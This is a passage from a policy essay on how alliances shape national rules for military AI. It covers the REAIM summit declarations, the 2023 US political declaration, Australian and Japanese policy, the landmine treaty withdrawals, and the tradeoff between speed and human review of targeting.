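India is outside both the alliances and the American declaration of 2023, but its framework still has headings on reliability, fairness and transparency. Some of the agreement among the six texts therefore probably comes from the wider debate about AI and would have existed without military cooperation. Cooperation may have made more difference to the headings India's framework lacks, on human responsibility and control, although an evaluators' manual might have left them out anyway.

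Governments can adopt the same term without adopting the same standard. In its comparison of general AI guidance, CSET found that governments that all promised explainability disagreed about who should receive the explanation and what it should cover. They also disagreed about who should be accountable for harm.

The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* shows how widely the United States could spread a set of principles. Its preamble requires military AI to be accountable within a responsible human chain of command. When Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* was published, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, and the number later reached 58. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) welcomed it as a blueprint for a growing consensus. The CNAS paper named Libya among the endorsers,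 which suggests that endorsing required little of a government.

The declaration might have become more demanding over time. Its endorsers held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. A process that depends on one state's support can end even if no other member objects to it.

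### Commitments that became orders

Australia's March 2026 settings are the best evidence that international promises can change national rules. The Australian Department of Defence presents them as implementing the 2023 declaration and the texts of the 2023 and 2024 summits on responsible military AI. Their reliability principle requires AI to perform against "well-defined use cases", almost the same phrase as NATO's. Unlike the international texts, the settings bind officials.

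Australia would probably have written some policy even without its international commitments. The department also based its principles on Australia's 2019 civilian AI ethics framework and a 2024 policy for the whole government. The international commitments may therefore have affected the timing and the military wording more than the decision to have rules.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) argues that Australia funds AI across almost its whole defence budget but does not govern it as widely. One example is an air battle management system costing between A$1.99 billion and A$3.15 billion, which should shorten the time between detecting a threat and responding. According to the article, this speed helps in routine operations but is dangerous in a crisis, when alerts could escalate the situation before diplomats can act. The article proposes thresholds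 at which the software must wait for human review.

The article traces the demand for speed mainly to Australia's own strategy, which depends on seeing further and deciding faster than an opponent, so this gap is hard to attribute to the alliance. However, AUKUS gives Australia earlier access to the technology, which may widen the gap.

### The summits after the American turn

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares support for the summits' three non-binding texts.

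| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. India is absent, as are eight NATO members: the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia.

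CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that governments unsure how their relations with Washington will develop find it hard to sign principles that Washington might oppose. American disapproval may have discouraged some governments, but 24 of NATO's 32 members signed without the United States, as did South Korea and the Philippines, which rely on American protection.

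The text that the remaining states agreed to mixes stronger and weaker recommendations. REAIM (2026) calls for a structured training phase before troops use an AI system in operations, and for tying each system to the uses for which testers have validated it. It also recommends audit trails and ways to report incidents. Other passages only invite states to "consider" risk assessments, or to share information where national security allows.

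The absence of the United States did not make the text stricter. The 2024 version included language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Just Security explains was China's main reason for rejecting it. RSIS notes that the 2026 version dropped this language because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, endorsed the 2026 text. This supports the prediction that wide agreement weakens a text, and makes it harder to blame the United States alone for the weaker language.

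### Did cooperation cause the American change?

The United States, the alliance's strongest member, lowered its written standards, but it would almost certainly have done so without its allies. Small Wars Journal lists layered reviews before deployment among the requirements that the June 2026 memorandum discarded. There is no sign that allies asked for the change, and the Trump administration was pursuing the same policy at home and at the United Nations. When it voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, it warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology.

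The allies also did not stop the United States from abandoning part of the common standard it had done most to raise, because they had copied American principles but had no veto over them. The strongest pressure in the other direction comes from Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that senators of both parties want more limits. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when the article appeared.

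Washington still wants allies to align with it, but on other matters. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan urges them to use American AI and adopt American export controls, Grantland and colleagues report. Tighter export controls are also a kind of higher standard. A powerful state has the most reason to press for strict standards where an ally's lax ones harm it directly, as when American technology leaks to China through that ally. It has less reason to press an ally about bias in the ally's own systems.

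### Have the allies loosened their rules?

No published text shows that the United Kingdom, NATO, Japan or Australia has loosened a written rule on military AI since the American change of January 2026. British project teams still work under JSP 936, and the ministry appears not to have published the revision that was due in November. NATO has kept its six principles. Japan still refuses to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, and Australia has introduced rules where it had none.

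This is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but it is limited. Eleven months is a short time for a government to rewrite a defence policy. NATO's full strategy is secret, and Britain's directive already lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet. If the strongest partner influences others mainly through its pace, practice will probably change before the documents do.

Japan is the clearest case of that pressure. On 4 September 2026 its Defense Ministry released an analysis of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, the ministry found that American forces had used AI to select targets and means of attack, and had greatly increased their speed and efficiency. It concluded that Japan's forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making. The government plans to reflect this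 conclusion in the coming revision of its security documents.

The ministry measured Japan's speed against the American military rather than Chinese or North Korean forces, which links the pressure for speed to the alliance. Without the alliance, Japan would still have studied Iran's drones and would probably still want more AI, but it would have had less reason to match the speed of American headquarters.

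Keeping pace does not by itself mean checking less. If software recommends r targets an hour and k officers check them, each target can receive at most:

60 × k ÷ r minutes

One officer checking 30 targets an hour has two minutes for each, while three officers sharing the work could spend six. Japan could handle more targets without weakening its checks if it trained more people. Each check would still take six minutes, however, so extra officers help with a large number of targets but not with one that is about to disappear. If the revised documents set a maximum decision time and staffing did not increase, the ministry would be lowering its standard in practice even if the ban on certain weapons survived.

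### Keeping the ability to refuse

France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030, and its armed forces ministry has framework agreements with the French company Mistral AI, according to Grantland and colleagues. Such investment helps French officials remain able to refuse an American model they dislike, because they have a domestic alternative.

Stanley-Lockman saw early that this could cause friction. France's approach and the 2021 Australian research report treated national sovereignty as part of responsible AI, which can conflict with buying systems that make a country dependent on the United States. For a state without a domestic supplier, E in the table above is large because refusing an ally's product means doing without the capability.

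Such a state could keep its ethics policy unchanged and still lose much of its influence over the systems it uses. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because a government may never raise an objection that it expects to fail. Japan's stake in the fighter programme gives it a much stronger position than it would have as one of many buyers of a finished American product.

### The landmine treaty: alliance or threat?

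Allies have recently abandoned a stricter written rule in another field. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. It has 164 parties, but the United States and India never joined, according to the American Society of International Law. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention.

The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the five withdrawals are the most ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* dates Poland's exit to 20 February and notes that the country had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016. Poland had therefore raised its standards in practice as well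 as in written policy before it reversed the policy.

At first sight, the recommendation by Poland and the Baltic states to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention looks like allies moving towards the looser American rule. Their ministers wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025), and spoke of defending NATO's eastern flank.

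The timing points to another cause, the threat from Russia. Lithuania joined the convention in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2025, *Legality and Reality*). The Baltic states then spent about 20 years in both the convention and NATO, and throughout that time they needed to operate with American forces, which had never accepted the ban. These governments reconsidered only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The ministers cited a sharp rise in military threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*.

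Finland is a harder case, because it joined NATO in 2023 and left the mine convention less than three years later. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove both decisions, so the order of events can't show whether Finland left because of the alliance or the threat from Russia. The threat doesn't explain everything either, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention.

Without NATO, the Baltic states would have had fewer allies against Russia and would probably have wanted mines sooner. They also joined the convention within about a year of entering NATO and the European Union in 2004, so wanting to belong to those groups may have helped to raise the standard. In 2025 the alliance permitted the change. In the Polish government's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the ministers thanked allies for their understanding and promised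 to remain committed to the law of armed conflict.

The same four states are missing from the list of endorsers of the 2026 summit text on AI, but Finland endorsed it. A government that feels threatened may want fewer limits on its weapons and still accept some international commitments. National AI policies are also easier to abandon than the mine convention. A defence ministry could withdraw its AI principles in a day, while leaving the convention requires six months' notice.

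### Speed against trust

Some argue that a strict partner puts its allies in danger. If one state's aircraft must wait for approval while another's may fire, the second state's crews may have to take the riskier missions, which is the unequal sharing of risk that Stanley-Lockman feared. In a defensive battle, delay can also endanger the partner directly. Suppose 20 attack drones approach an allied camp over two minutes and a single operator needs eight seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 15 shots, so five drones get through.

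In Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*, Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, raises a technical objection to requiring human approval of each attack. Approval depends on a reliable radio link, he argues, and a force that has such a link might as well fly the aircraft remotely. He also doubts that a human approver would necessarily improve the results, because people tend to follow the machine's suggestion.

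The drone attack is the strongest case for speed, but the six parties differ least on it, so a strict ally would not need to slow anyone down. The argument applies more to strikes against people and crewed vehicles, where the rules really differ. Many of these strikes follow hours of planning, so a few more minutes of checking would make little difference.

The opposing argument is that an unsafe system slows a coalition more than a careful one does. Its effects build up with use. If a system has a probability p of hitting friendly forces in each engagement, the chance of at least one such accident in N engagements is:

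1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the chance of an accident is half a per cent per engagement, the chance of at least one over 200 engagements is 63 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, it is about 10 per cent. After an accident, the injured ally may ground the system, withhold its data or impose a caveat. If it does, the coalition loses more time than the checks would have taken. CEPA has argued that whether people will use a tool depends partly on the legal and ethical choices governments make when they build it.

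History supports this only in part. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for an enemy missile, killing both crew. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Britain stayed in the coalition, so an alliance with enough at stake can survive a deadly failure. But the two states were not designing the weapon together, and a partner that had paid for the software and received a misleading test file might react differently.

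*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats technology as a possible obstacle or aid to cooperation, and which it becomes here depends mainly on the mission. Partners could allow fast, supervised fire against drones and missiles and require slower checks for planned strikes. The hardest targets fall between these two cases. If a mobile missile launcher stops beside a village for five minutes, an officer who needs six minutes to check it will let it go, and it may then fire on an ally's soldiers. An officer who checks for two minutes can stop the launcher but is more likely to overlook a family parked behind it.
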